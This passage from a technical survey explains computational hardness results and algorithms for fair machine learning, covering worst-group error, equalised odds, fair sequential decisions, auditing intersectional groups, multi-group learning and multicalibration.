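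The three pairs show that a fixed predictor can be much worse than a random one, but they do not make the best fixed predictor hard to find. We can quickly check whether some labelling splits every pair, however many there are. We label one input +, its partners −, their partners +, and so on, until every input is labelled or some input needs both labels. With triples, deciding whether some labelling gives every set at least one + and one − is already NP-hard. This problem is called set splitting.

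Larsen and colleagues use sets of many points, for which a good fixed labelling can do as well as the coin. Their proof starts from *discrepancy minimisation*, the problem of labelling $n$ points + or − so that each of $n$ given sets is split as evenly as possible. In 2011 Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of input:

- Some labelling splits every set exactly in half.
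- Every labelling leaves some set with at least $c\sqrt n$ more points of one label than of the other, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

To turn this into a learning problem, we make two groups from each set, as with the pairs. Both groups contain the $m$ points of the set in equal proportions, but one labels them all + and the other labels them all −. If a predictor labels $p$ of the points + and the other $m-p$ points −, the larger of its two error rates is

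$$\frac12+\frac{|p-(m-p)|}{2m}.$$

When a perfect split exists, some fixed predictor has an error of exactly 50% on all $2n$ groups. Otherwise, since $m$ is at most $n$, every fixed predictor has an error of at least $\tfrac12+c/(2\sqrt n)$ on some group. A training algorithm with a precision finer than that gap would distinguish the two cases. We would only have to run it and measure the worst-group error of the result. If the algorithm were fast, it would solve an NP-hard problem. (It may use random numbers, so the proof assumes that no fast randomised algorithm solves such problems, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.)

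The theorem applies to linear classifiers and to every other class of models that can label some easily found set of $n$ points in all possible ways. More data would not help, because the problem remains hard even for a learner that knows every group's distribution exactly. Combining models would not help either, because the proof covers any predictor that is fast to train and to use.

The construction also works when the best achievable error is below 50%. If 90% of each group is one easy input on which all the groups agree, the best worst-group error falls to 5%, and the gap between the two cases shrinks to a tenth of its size. The problem becomes easy only when some model in the class makes no errors on any group. Known algorithms then find a fixed predictor in polynomial time.

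The proof needs the number of groups to grow. If the number of groups $K$ is constant and we can list the points and label them freely, we can go through the points one at a time and keep a table of the achievable group errors. If we round each point's contribution to a multiple of $\epsilon/n$, the table has roughly $(n/\epsilon)^K$ entries, which is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\epsilon$.

### When the groups agree about labels

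In all the hard cases, the same input has different labels in different groups. Larsen and colleagues show that a fixed predictor is no longer hard to find if each input has the same label probabilities in every group, even if the groups differ in how common each input is. This condition always holds when the input reveals group membership, because everyone with the same input then belongs to the same groups.

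Their method has three steps:

1. Train a randomised predictor whose worst-group error is within $\epsilon/2$ of the target.
2. Draw about $1/\epsilon^2$ further examples from each group, ignoring logarithmic factors. Whenever an input appears often enough to have a clear majority label, make that label the permanent answer.
3. For every other input, draw a model from the mixture once and keep its answer for that input.

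Because the groups agree on the majority label, choosing it in the second step is best for all of them. Each remaining input is either rare or has labels close to an even split, so its answer has little effect on any group's error. The independent draws then average out, and each group's actual error is close to its expected error. In the three-point example, the groups disagree about the majority label, and each input makes up half of a group, so there are too few draws to average out.

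A developer can use a short formula called a hash function instead of storing an answer for every possible input. The function turns each input into a random-looking number that determines its answer, and the same input always produces the same number. The method requires a finite number of possible inputs, which is true of anything a computer stores.

A predictor that always gives the same patient the same answer can still use different models for two patients with almost identical records. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives a related method for a single population. It divides the inputs into regions of low probability and assigns one randomly drawn model to each region, so patients in the same region share a model. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies groups defined by the input. If a computer can put the inputs in order, Okoroafor's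 fixed predictor needs no more calls to the solver than the randomised one, and no more examples apart from logarithmic factors.

These methods still use random numbers during training. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) removes that randomness too, for related guarantees, by testing a list of candidate random seeds on held-out data and choosing the best one. This step may take too long to run in practice.

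### Equal error rates

Many fairness rules require equality between groups instead of a low worst-group loss. *Equalised odds*, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires every group to have the same share of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome. A lender that follows it approves creditworthy men at the same rate as creditworthy women. It also approves men who would default at the same rate as women who would default.

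Like the gap penalties discussed earlier, this rule is not monotone. If a lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy men and 20% of creditworthy women, it can equalise those rates by refusing another 10% of the creditworthy men. Without monotonicity, the rule can also lose convexity, because the gap $|L_A-L_B|$ is convex in the two losses but need not be convex in the model's parameters. This is why capping the gap on the six points allowed two separate ranges of slopes.

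Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that requiring equalised odds can make an easy problem intractable with just two groups. The easy problem is to minimise the average hinge loss of a linear predictor. Equalised odds requires the predictor's yes-or-no answers, given by the sign of its score, to have the same true and false positive rates in both groups. Let $L^\star$ be the lowest hinge loss of any linear predictor that meets this requirement. Finding a predictor with a loss below $L^\star+\tfrac18$, and with rates that differ by less than $\tfrac18$ between the groups, takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the predictor can be non-linear or randomised. The proof relies on a common assumption in learning theory, that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations has no near-solution.

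In their proof, Woodworth and colleagues give one group the data from a classification problem that Amit Daniely had shown to be hard. Under the same assumption, Daniely had shown that it can be hard to find any predictor noticeably better than guessing, even when some half-space classifies most examples correctly. The other group has only two distinct inputs, with probabilities chosen so that a predictor with a low overall loss and similar rates in both groups must classify the first group well. If the best half-space misclassifies 5% of the first group, any predictor that meets the theorem's conditions misclassifies at most 41% of it, which would be enough to solve Daniely's problem.

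### A reduction for equal error rates

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, nevertheless give a general method for imposing equal rates. They allow randomised predictors, which turns equal rates into linear equations in the mixing probabilities. The problem is then again a game between a learner and a regulator:

$$\min_Q\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathrm{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q)-c_k\big).$$

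Here $Q$ is the randomised predictor, $\gamma_k(Q)$ measures how much a rate in one group differs from the overall rate, and $c_k$ is the largest difference allowed. The regulator raises the penalty $\lambda_k$ when $\gamma_k(Q)$ exceeds $c_k$.

For fixed charges, the learner's task is to minimise a weighted count of errors. Suppose a lender must approve equal shares of two equally large groups, a rule known as *demographic parity*, but currently approves too many applicants from group A. A charge of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in A and subtracts 0.2 from the cost of approving anyone in B. The examples then have these weights:

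| | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Applicants who would default | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the adjustment exceeds 1, refusal has a lower adjusted loss than approval, even for applicants in A who would repay. The method then gives the solver those examples with their labels reversed, which trains the model to get them wrong.

The total of the charges must have an upper limit $B$. With two groups and equalised odds, the method needs at most $16B^2\ln 9/\nu^2$ rounds. The error on the training data is then within $2\nu$ of the lowest possible, and the rates exceed their limits by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. Setting $\nu=0.025$ and $B=21$ keeps both figures to at most 0.05 and gives a bound of about 25 million rounds. The corresponding bound for the worst-group objective with two groups is 139 rounds. As with the caps on group losses, the bound grows as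 $1/\epsilon^4$, but the algorithm can stop much sooner.

The limits apply to each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups can differ from each other by up to twice the limit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) includes this point in its documentation of the method for AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit.

When there are only two groups, developers can avoid randomised predictors by trying a grid of penalties, training one fixed classifier for each and choosing the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. This means searching over one number for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, the search covers three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

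A fixed classifier may also be unable to equalise the rates exactly. Suppose the training data contain two creditworthy people from one group and three from the other. A fixed classifier can approve none, half or all of the first group and none, one third, two thirds or all of the second, so the rates match only if it approves all five people or none. A randomised predictor can equalise the rates at any value from 0 to 1.

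This reduction is consistent with the hardness theorem because the two start from different solvers. Agarwal and colleagues assume a solver that minimises weighted errors, which is already NP-hard for half-spaces. Woodworth and colleagues start with the hinge loss, which is easy to minimise, and show that it is no longer easy once the fairness rule is added. Requiring equal error rates is therefore only modestly harder than minimising the error count, since it takes a polynomial number of solver calls, but it can be far harder than minimising a convex surrogate.

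In practice, developers use the reduction with a surrogate and lose the guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as solvers on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Their method removed much of the disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the Dutch census data.

### Cheaper ways to equalise

Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting a trained model's answers, at different rates in each group. This takes little computation, but Woodworth and colleagues show that it can lose almost all of the model's accuracy. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment with 5% error, and payment history alone predicts it with 10% error. Among applicants with the same true outcome, payment history is unrelated to group. A model that minimises its errors then uses only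 the group. The adjustment uses only the group and the model's answer, which now carry the same information, so it can equalise error rates between groups only by treating everyone alike, which gives 50% error. A predictor based on payment history would have equalised them with 10% error.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the rule approximately during training, then making a small adjustment. If the trained model's rates differ by at most $\alpha$, the adjustment needs to add at most $\alpha$ to its error. But the training step still has the computational difficulty that the adjustment was meant to avoid.

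They also propose a weaker rule that is easy to optimise. For a score $R$, a group indicator $A$ and an outcome $Y$, it requires

$$\mathrm{cov}(R,A)\,\mathrm{var}(Y)=\mathrm{cov}(R,Y)\,\mathrm{cov}(Y,A).$$

Under this rule, the score can be correlated with the group only to the extent that both are correlated with the outcome. For a linear score, the rule is a single linear equation in the model's parameters, so minimising any convex loss remains a convex problem. If the features, group and outcome are jointly normal, the rule is equivalent to equalised odds for linear scores. Otherwise, a model can satisfy it and still have unequal error rates.

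Some other rules do not fit Agarwal and colleagues' linear form. *Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. This share is a ratio whose denominator depends on whom the model approves. Alabi and colleagues' grid method can handle such ratios for a small constant number of groups if the formula is changed slightly so that it does not jump when the model approves almost nobody. The number of grid points still grows as rapidly as before.

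### Sequences of decisions

So far, predictions have not affected one another. In a *Markov decision process*, a decision-maker observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The total reward over $T$ steps is the *return*, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

The usual objective is the highest expected return, which plays the role of the lowest average loss. It obeys a simple recursion named after Richard Bellman. If $V_t(s)$ is the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, then

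$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

To find the best policy, we start from the last step and work backwards. With 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{2000}$ fixed policies, but this recursion needs only about 400,000 multiplications. The method works because rewards already received add the same amount to every option, so they do not affect which action is best. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

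The worst-group objective does not obey the same recursion. For example, a city might make two decisions, where the first always benefits district A by 1 and the second can benefit either A or B by 1. If we look only at the second decision, the fairest choice is to toss a coin, which gives A an expected total of 1.5 and B only 0.5. Giving the second benefit to B would give each district a total of 1.

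Linear programming still solves this problem. Let $z_t(s,a)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ and choosing action $a$. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, explain, a known result describes all the achievable values of $z$ by linear constraints. The main constraint is that the probability of reaching a state equals the probability of then taking some action there:

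$$\sum_a z_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,z_t(s,a).$$

The expected return of group $g$ is $\sum_{t,s,a}r_g(s,a)z_t(s,a)$, which is also linear. We can therefore maximise a number $v$ after adding one constraint per group, that its expected return is at least $v$. In a problem with 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, this linear program has 4,001 variables. Its solution is generally a randomised policy that chooses each action in proportion to $z_t(s,a)$. The argument applies only when all the groups share states and transition probabilities, as districts do when one sequence of decisions affects them all.

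### Why controlling variance is hard

An investor may want a steady return as well as a high one. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has an expected return of at least $\lambda$ and a variance of at most $v$.

The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two sets with the same total. For each list, the proof constructs a decision process. With probability ½, the process ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the decision-maker goes through the numbers one by one and chooses to gain or lose each amount. The variance of the return is zero only if the gains and losses always cancel, which requires an equal division of the numbers. With 5, 8, 9 and 12, the decision-maker can gain 5 and 12 and lose 8 and 9. With 5, 8, 9 and 14, no equal division exists, so every policy has a positive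 variance. Randomising does not help, because any chance of a non-zero total adds variance. Maximising the expected return in the same process is trivial, since the best policy always chooses the gain.

Controlling variance can also require a decision-maker who has been unexpectedly lucky to take losses later on purpose, to bring the return back to its usual level. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the first step pays 0 or 1 at random, and the decision-maker then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Choosing the opposite of the first payment guarantees a total of 1 with no variance, but this is only possible if the decision-maker remembers the first payment.

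If the policy can keep a running total of its rewards, the hardness depends on very large or very precise numbers. Suppose rewards are whole numbers between −100 and 100. After 20 steps the total has at most 4,001 values, so we can add it to the state and use linear programming to find the lowest variance for a given expected return. If the rewards can be as large as $10^{20}$, the total has about $4\times10^{21}$ values. Rounding the rewards avoids this growth. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm for general rewards that allows a small error in both the mean and the variance. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards, the size of the problem and the required precision.

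Without a running total, the problem is NP-hard even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions, such as "$x_2$ is true" or "$x_4$ is false", and at least one of them must hold. The process picks a clause at random, and the policy picks one of its conditions, for a reward of 1 or −1 depending on whether the condition requires its variable to be true or false. The policy then moves to a state for that variable, where it must choose the opposite reward to reach a total of zero. Several clauses lead to the same state, and the policy's choice there cannot depend on which clause came before, so it must make the same choice for all of them, just as a variable must have a single truth value.

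*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that previous work lacked an efficient approach to this problem and proposes a new algorithm. The hardness proof still applies to any exact method.

### Which objectives allow a recursion

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify the objectives that a Bellman-style recursion can optimise exactly. They consider a recursion that keeps the full distribution of future returns in each state, and at each step chooses the action whose distribution scores highest. For this to find the best policy in every decision process, the score must have two properties:

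- *Independence*: this is the axiom from the expected-utility theorem. Without it, the best action in one state could depend on what would have happened in another.
- *Translation*: adding the same constant to every return does not reverse the ranking. Otherwise, the best action could depend on rewards already received.

By the expected-utility theorem, a continuous score that satisfies independence must rank distributions by the average of some utility function $f$. Translation then requires $f(x+c)$ to rank distributions in the same way as $f(x)$, which means that

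$$f(x+c)=a(c)\,f(x)+b(c)$$

for every constant $c$, with $a(c)$ positive. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation, if we leave out constant functions. Writing $W$ for the return, every continuous score that works must therefore rank policies in the same way as

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda W}\big]$$

for some $\lambda$, where the limit at $\lambda=0$ is the ordinary mean. With a negative $\lambda$, maximising this score is the same as minimising the tilted loss, with $-W$ as the loss and $t=-\lambda$. Cousins's scale axiom excluded the tilted loss as a way of combining group losses, but here it is the only alternative to the mean. The exponential works because $e^{\lambda(W_1+W_2)}=e^{\lambda W_1}e^{\lambda W_2}$, so past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor.

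Variances, medians and tail averages do not have both properties. We can still optimise tail averages by adding the running total to the state, but Marthe and colleagues note that this takes much more computation in practice. Their theorem rules out one kind of algorithm, but does not prove that every excluded objective is NP-hard.

Evaluating a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. A recursion can calculate a policy's variance exactly by tracking the mean and mean square together. For a tail average, the recursion can approximate each distribution of returns by $N$ values. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error over $T$ steps is at most proportional to $T^2/N$, so doubling the number of steps requires four times as many values for the same guarantee.

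This list of objectives applies when all rewards count equally. If later rewards count for less, as in much of reinforcement learning, the recursion for the exponential score has to use a different value of $\lambda$ at each step, so the best action in a given state can change over time.

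## Proofs about groups too numerous to list

The worst-group reduction keeps a separate weight for every group, so a developer has to list the groups first. A short list can miss the people whom a model treats worst. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which half the population is black, half is white, and each half is split equally between men and women. A model that accepts all the black men and white women, and nobody else, accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people. Separate checks on race and gender therefore show no disparity, even though the model rejects every black woman and every white man.

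Adding the intersections to the list is practical only when there are few attributes. For each of $a$ yes-no attributes, an intersection can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which gives $3^a$ groups, or 3.5 billion for 20 attributes. The worst-group reduction would need only 4,395 rounds at $\epsilon=0.05$, but each round would have to update up to 3.5 billion weights. Small decision trees describe even more groups. A tree with three questions in a row about 100 yes-no features has up to seven questions and eight endpoints, so there are about $2.6\times10^{16}$ ways to write one, although many describe the same group.

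We can't protect every possible subset either. Any imperfect classifier does badly on the set of people it misclassifies, and Kearns and colleagues regard a complaint on behalf of that set as a form of overfitting. Researchers therefore choose a class $\mathcal G$ of groups with short descriptions and limited VC dimension $d_G$. The amount of data needed then stays manageable, and the main difficulty is computation.

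### Finding the worst-treated group

*Auditing* means searching $\mathcal G$ for a group that a finished model treats differently from everyone else. Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness to a group as $\alpha\,|r_g-r|$, where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population, $r_g$ is its acceptance rate and $r$ is the overall rate. The factor $\alpha$ gives small groups less weight, so a gap of 50 percentage points for 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of one point for half the population.

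They prove that auditing is equivalent to a standard problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, some rule in a class predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find a rule that also beats guessing, though perhaps by less. To turn an audit into a learning problem for a model that accepts half of all people:

1. Replace each person's label with the model's decision.
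2. Read each group as a rule that predicts "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else.
3. Suppose the group has share $\alpha$ and acceptance rate $\tfrac12+\beta$. The rule is right about the accepted members, who make up $\alpha(\tfrac12+\beta)$ of the population, and about the rejected non-members, who make up $\tfrac12-\alpha(\tfrac12-\beta)$.

Adding the two shares gives the rule's accuracy:

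$$\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta.$$

The unfairness $\alpha\beta$ is therefore half the rule's advantage over guessing. In the race and gender example, black men have $\alpha=\tfrac14$ and $\beta=\tfrac12$, so "accept black men only" correctly predicts 75% of the model's decisions. If a group's acceptance rate is below average, the opposite rule has the same advantage.

The argument also works in reverse. If we treat the labels in a learning problem with equally many positives and negatives as a model's decisions, an auditor who finds an unfairly treated group has found a rule that predicts the labels better than guessing. A fast auditing algorithm would therefore be a fast learning algorithm. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every such learning problem when the rules are intersections of attributes or half-spaces, so auditing for the groups those rules define is intractable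 in the worst case. Woodworth and colleagues showed that training a model with equal error rates can be hard with two groups, but here even checking an already trained model is hard.

The same proof covers false positive rates if we keep only the people whose true outcome is negative, but it requires a rate of one half. If a model accepts 10% of people, the rule "reject everyone" is 90% accurate, and that accuracy is not evidence of unfairness. In practice, a weighted solver over groups removes this restriction. We give each accepted person a weight of $1-r$ and each rejected person a weight of $-r$. A group's total weight, divided by the number of people, equals $\alpha(r_g-r)$. The group with the largest total is the most favoured, and reversing the signs finds the least favoured.

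Ordinary machine learning software can therefore do audits, and often does well on real data despite the worst-case result. But if it finds no unfairly treated group, it may have missed one.

Kearns and colleagues also use the audit during training. As in the earlier reductions, a learner plays against a regulator, but the regulator no longer stores a weight for every group. In each round it calls a solver to find the worst-treated group and puts the whole penalty on that group. The learner calls its own solver on the accumulated penalties plus some random noise, which keeps its choices from changing too sharply between rounds. The resulting randomised predictor's error is within $\nu$ of the lowest possible, and its unfairness exceeds the allowed limit by at most a constant times $\nu$. The number of rounds is polynomial, but with 10,000 examples, $\nu=0.05$ and a 5% chance of failure, the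 proof uses 236 million. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler procedure with no polynomial guarantee and replaced both solvers with linear regression.

### One predictor that suits every group

A model can equalise acceptance rates or error rates by treating some people worse. *Multi-group learning*, which Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona formalised in 2021, instead asks for one predictor $f$ that does nearly as well on each group as the best model for that group. If $\mathcal H$ is the class of ordinary models and $g(X)$ is 1 for members of group $g$ and 0 for others, the condition is

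$$\mathbb E\Big[g(X)\big(\ell(f(X),Y)-\ell(h(X),Y)\big)\Big]\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G \text{ and } h\in\mathcal H.$$

The left side is the group's share of the population multiplied by how much worse $f$ does on the group than $h$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a group that makes up 10% of the population can have an excess loss of up to 0.1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the inequality doesn't protect a group that makes up less than 1%.

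The predictor $f$ doesn't have to belong to $\mathcal H$. On the six points, it can use slope 4 for inputs below 3 and slope 1 above, which gives both groups zero loss.

When groups overlap, the best model for each can disagree about the people they share, such as an elderly patient at a rural clinic. Even then, a predictor that gives every input the answer with the lowest expected loss does at least as well as any model on any group, because the input determines who is in each group. Unlike the worst-group objective, the goal of matching the best model on every group therefore involves no trade-off between groups. The problem is to find such a predictor with limited data and computation.

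A simple method starts with one model and builds a list of corrections to it. It looks for a group $g$ and a model $h$ that violate the condition, adds the rule "for members of $g$, use $h$" to the front of the list, and repeats. Each correction lowers the overall average loss by more than $\epsilon$, so if losses are between 0 and 1, the method makes at most $1/\epsilon$ corrections. Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu proposed a method of this kind, and Okoroafor notes that it needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ examples, which is more than necessary. The method also needs a solver that can search for $g$ and $h$ together.

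### When every group has a perfect model

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every group has some model in $\mathcal H$ that makes no errors on it. The paper defines a *combined model* as one that matches some member of $\mathcal H$ on each group, possibly a different member for each group. The obvious method is to find a combined model that makes no errors on the training data.

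The number of examples this method needs grows only as $1/\epsilon$, apart from logarithms, as it does for a single population with a perfect model. This is surprising because the class of combined models can have infinite VC dimension. For example, if every input is its own group and $\mathcal H$ contains only "always yes" and "always no", every possible labelling is a combined model. The method still works because a group's error depends only on how the combined model behaves within that group, where it acts like one ordinary model.

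Finding the combined model is NP-hard, however. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions, such as "$x_2$ is true", and exactly one condition in each clause must hold. Ardeshir and colleagues translate the puzzle as follows:

- There is one input for each variable and one for each clause.
- Each clause has a group, which contains the clause's own input and the inputs for its three variables.
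- The models built for a clause label the variables so that exactly one of its conditions holds. They label that clause's input + and all other clause inputs −.
- The training data contain every clause input, labelled +.

Within a clause's group, only a model built for that clause labels the clause's input correctly. A combined model with no errors therefore makes exactly one condition hold in every clause. It also gives each variable a single label, so its labels solve the puzzle. For example, suppose one clause lists "$x_1$ is true", "$x_2$ is true" and "$x_3$ is true", and another is the same except that it lists "$x_3$ is false". Each clause has three solutions on its own, but no assignment satisfies both. Each group therefore has suitable models, but a suitable model for one group always labels at least one shared variable differently from a suitable model for the other.

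This problem is difficult because the groups' models must agree wherever the groups overlap. There are only as many groups as clauses, and finding a single model in $\mathcal H$ that matches a given set of labels takes little computation.

Ardeshir and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the models disagree. They use half of the data to train one model per group, and the other half to learn how to combine the models by weighted voting. A model votes on an input only if its group contains that input. Okoroafor gives a version in which every model starts with a weight of 1. A wrong vote halves a model's weight, and when the majority is wrong, a correct vote multiplies the model's weight by 1.5.

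The total weight never rises, because whenever the majority is wrong, the models that lose weight together held at least as much as those that gain it. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and one group's model is always right. Each time the vote is wrong about a member of that group, the model's weight grows by half. After 18 such mistakes its weight would be 1,478, more than the total of 1,000, so the vote can make at most 17 mistakes on the group, however many examples there are. The final predictor takes a majority vote over the voting rules used during the process. It need not be a combined model, so the hardness proof doesn't apply. The method runs in polynomial time if an ordinary solver does and the list of groups is not too long.

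### Searching for groups and models together

Okoroafor handles groups too numerous to list, without assuming perfect models, by using a solver that searches for a group and a model jointly. The method is a game between a predictor and an opponent that looks for pairs $(g,h)$ in which the model $h$ beats the predictor on the group $g$.

In each round the opponent draws many pairs, each made up of a group and a model, by calling the joint solver on past examples with random noise added. Given an input, the predictor picks at random one of the drawn pairs whose group contains the input and copies that model's answer. Whatever the true label is, the predictor's expected loss equals the average loss of the drawn models that apply, so the opponent's average gain from the drawn pairs is zero. Over many rounds, the opponent's choices do nearly as well as the best fixed pair. Since the opponent gains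 almost nothing, no fixed pair can beat the predictor by much.

If $d_H$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, the method needs about

$$\frac{d_G+d_H}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Okoroafor proves that, under mild conditions on the two classes, even a learner with unlimited computation needs this many. Using only a solver therefore costs no extra data. The saving over methods that need $1/\epsilon^3$ examples is a factor of 100 at $\epsilon=0.01$. The number of solver calls is roughly the square of the number of examples, though. With $d_G+d_H=20$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is about 64 million calls.

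A joint solver is also much harder to obtain than an ordinary one. Okoroafor shows that developers cannot, in general, build one from a solver for groups and another for models unless P = NP. His proof uses *maximum cut*, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides.

Suppose the network has $n$ points. In the construction, each group corresponds to a choice of signs $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and each model to a choice of signs $t_1,\dots,t_n$. One query to the joint solver then amounts to maximising

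$$(n+1)\sum_i s_it_i-\sum_{i,j\text{ linked}}\big(s_it_j+s_jt_i\big).$$

If we fix the group, each $t_j$ appears in its own term, so the best model is easy to find. The best group for a fixed model is also easy to find. But when we choose both, the large first term makes it optimal to set $t=s$, and the total becomes $n(n+1)-2m+4c$, where $m$ is the number of links and $c$ is the number that run between the two sides. The best pair therefore gives the maximum cut.

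A search that alternates between the two solvers can stop before it reaches the highest total. With three points that are all linked to one another, and every sign starting as +, the total is 6. Changing only the model or only the group can't improve it, so the search stops there. Putting one point on the other side in both the group and the model raises the total to 14.

Kearns and colleagues could use separate solvers because they compare each group with the overall rate, so once the classifier is fixed, they only have to find the group. Multi-group learning compares each group with its own best model, so the search covers pairs of a group and a model. Okoroafor's proof shows that two separate solvers can't always replace a joint one, but it doesn't show that learning requires a joint solver. It is still unknown whether, in general, a method can avoid the joint problem and need as few examples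 as one that solves it.

### When each input belongs to few groups

An ordinary solver for $\mathcal H$ is enough if every input belongs to at most $k$ groups and a computer can list those groups. The groups' shares of the population then add up to at most $k$, so at most $k/\epsilon$ groups have a share of $\epsilon$ or more. Smaller groups meet the condition automatically when losses lie between 0 and 1.

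To find the larger groups, Okoroafor's algorithm draws a sample of inputs, lists the groups that contain each one and keeps the groups that appear often. It then trains one model for each and combines the models by weighted voting, much as Ardeshir and colleagues do. This takes at most

$$\frac{2k}{\epsilon}$$

calls to the solver, and the number of examples grows only with $\log k$.

The saving is largest when attributes have many possible values. Five attributes with 20 values each give $21^5$, or about 4.1 million, intersections, because an intersection can fix each attribute to one of its values or ignore it. But each person belongs to only $2^5=32$ of them, so 1,280 calls are enough at $\epsilon=0.05$. If the groups are countries, regions, towns and streets, each address belongs to four groups and 160 calls are enough, however many streets there are. For intersections, the bound doubles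 with each added attribute and reaches about 42 million calls at 20 attributes. The bound is also of little use for groups described by decision trees, since one person can belong to an enormous number of them.

### Multicalibration

Hospitals often use a risk score instead of a yes-no prediction. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the bad outcome. A calibrated score can still be far off for particular groups. If half of those patients are old with a true risk of 50%, and half are young with a true risk of 10%, the score is right on average but 20 percentage points too low for the old patients and 20 too high for the young ones.

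*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a class. Let $h(X)$ be $+1$ for a group's members and $-1$ for everyone else. A score $p$ has a multicalibration error of at most $\epsilon$ if

$$\sum_v\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[h(X)\,\mathbf 1\{p(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every group},$$

where the sum runs over the values $v$ that the score can take, and $\mathbf 1\{p(X)=v\}$ is 1 when the score is $v$ and 0 otherwise. If every patient in the example has a score of 0.3, the error is 0.2. A multicalibrated score is useful for more than fairness, because simple adjustments turn it into nearly optimal decisions for a wide range of losses.

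For multi-group learning, restricting the learner to a solver did not increase the amount of data it needed. For multicalibration it can. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, compares learners that can inspect the class of groups directly with learners that can only make polynomially many calls to a weighted solver. If the class has VC dimension $d$, the two kinds of learner need about

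$$\frac1{\epsilon^3}+\frac d{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac d{\epsilon^3}$$

examples respectively, ignoring logarithms. The second figure is a proven minimum when $d$ lies between about $1/\epsilon$ and some fixed power of $1/\epsilon$. In that range, it is larger by a factor of about $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, the formulas give about 100 million and 10 billion examples.

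The extra factor comes from the absolute values. A score can be too high at some values and too low at others, and a single solver call can only add up errors whose signs the learner has chosen in advance. A score with 101 possible values has $2^{101}$ sign patterns. Okoroafor's algorithm replaces them with 256 fixed patterns, at least one of which always captures about a tenth of the total error. The learner must therefore measure errors about ten times as precisely, which takes a hundred times as much data. This is still a large improvement, because earlier algorithms that relied on a solver needed at least $1/\epsilon^7$ examples.

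To prove that some extra data are unavoidable, Okoroafor divides the inputs into roughly $1/\epsilon$ blocks of about $d$ inputs each. In every block, the probability of the outcome is a central value plus or minus $8\epsilon$, with a hidden sign for each input. Some groups consist of whole blocks, which force the score to stay near the central values. A few *planted* groups follow the hidden signs, apart from a random flip of each block, and any score that doesn't track the signs has a detectable error on these groups.

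A solver that returned a planted group would reveal the hidden signs, so the class also contains exponentially many random groups. For any query that doesn't already depend on the hidden signs, one of the random groups is very likely to score at least as well as the planted ones, and the solver can return it instead. The learner then has to work out the signs from the data. There are about $d/\epsilon$ inputs, and distinguishing a probability of $c+8\epsilon$ from $c-8\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of each, so the learner needs about $d/\epsilon^3$ observations in total. A learner that can list the groups can instead test each one on the whole dataset, which pools the evidence from all the inputs.

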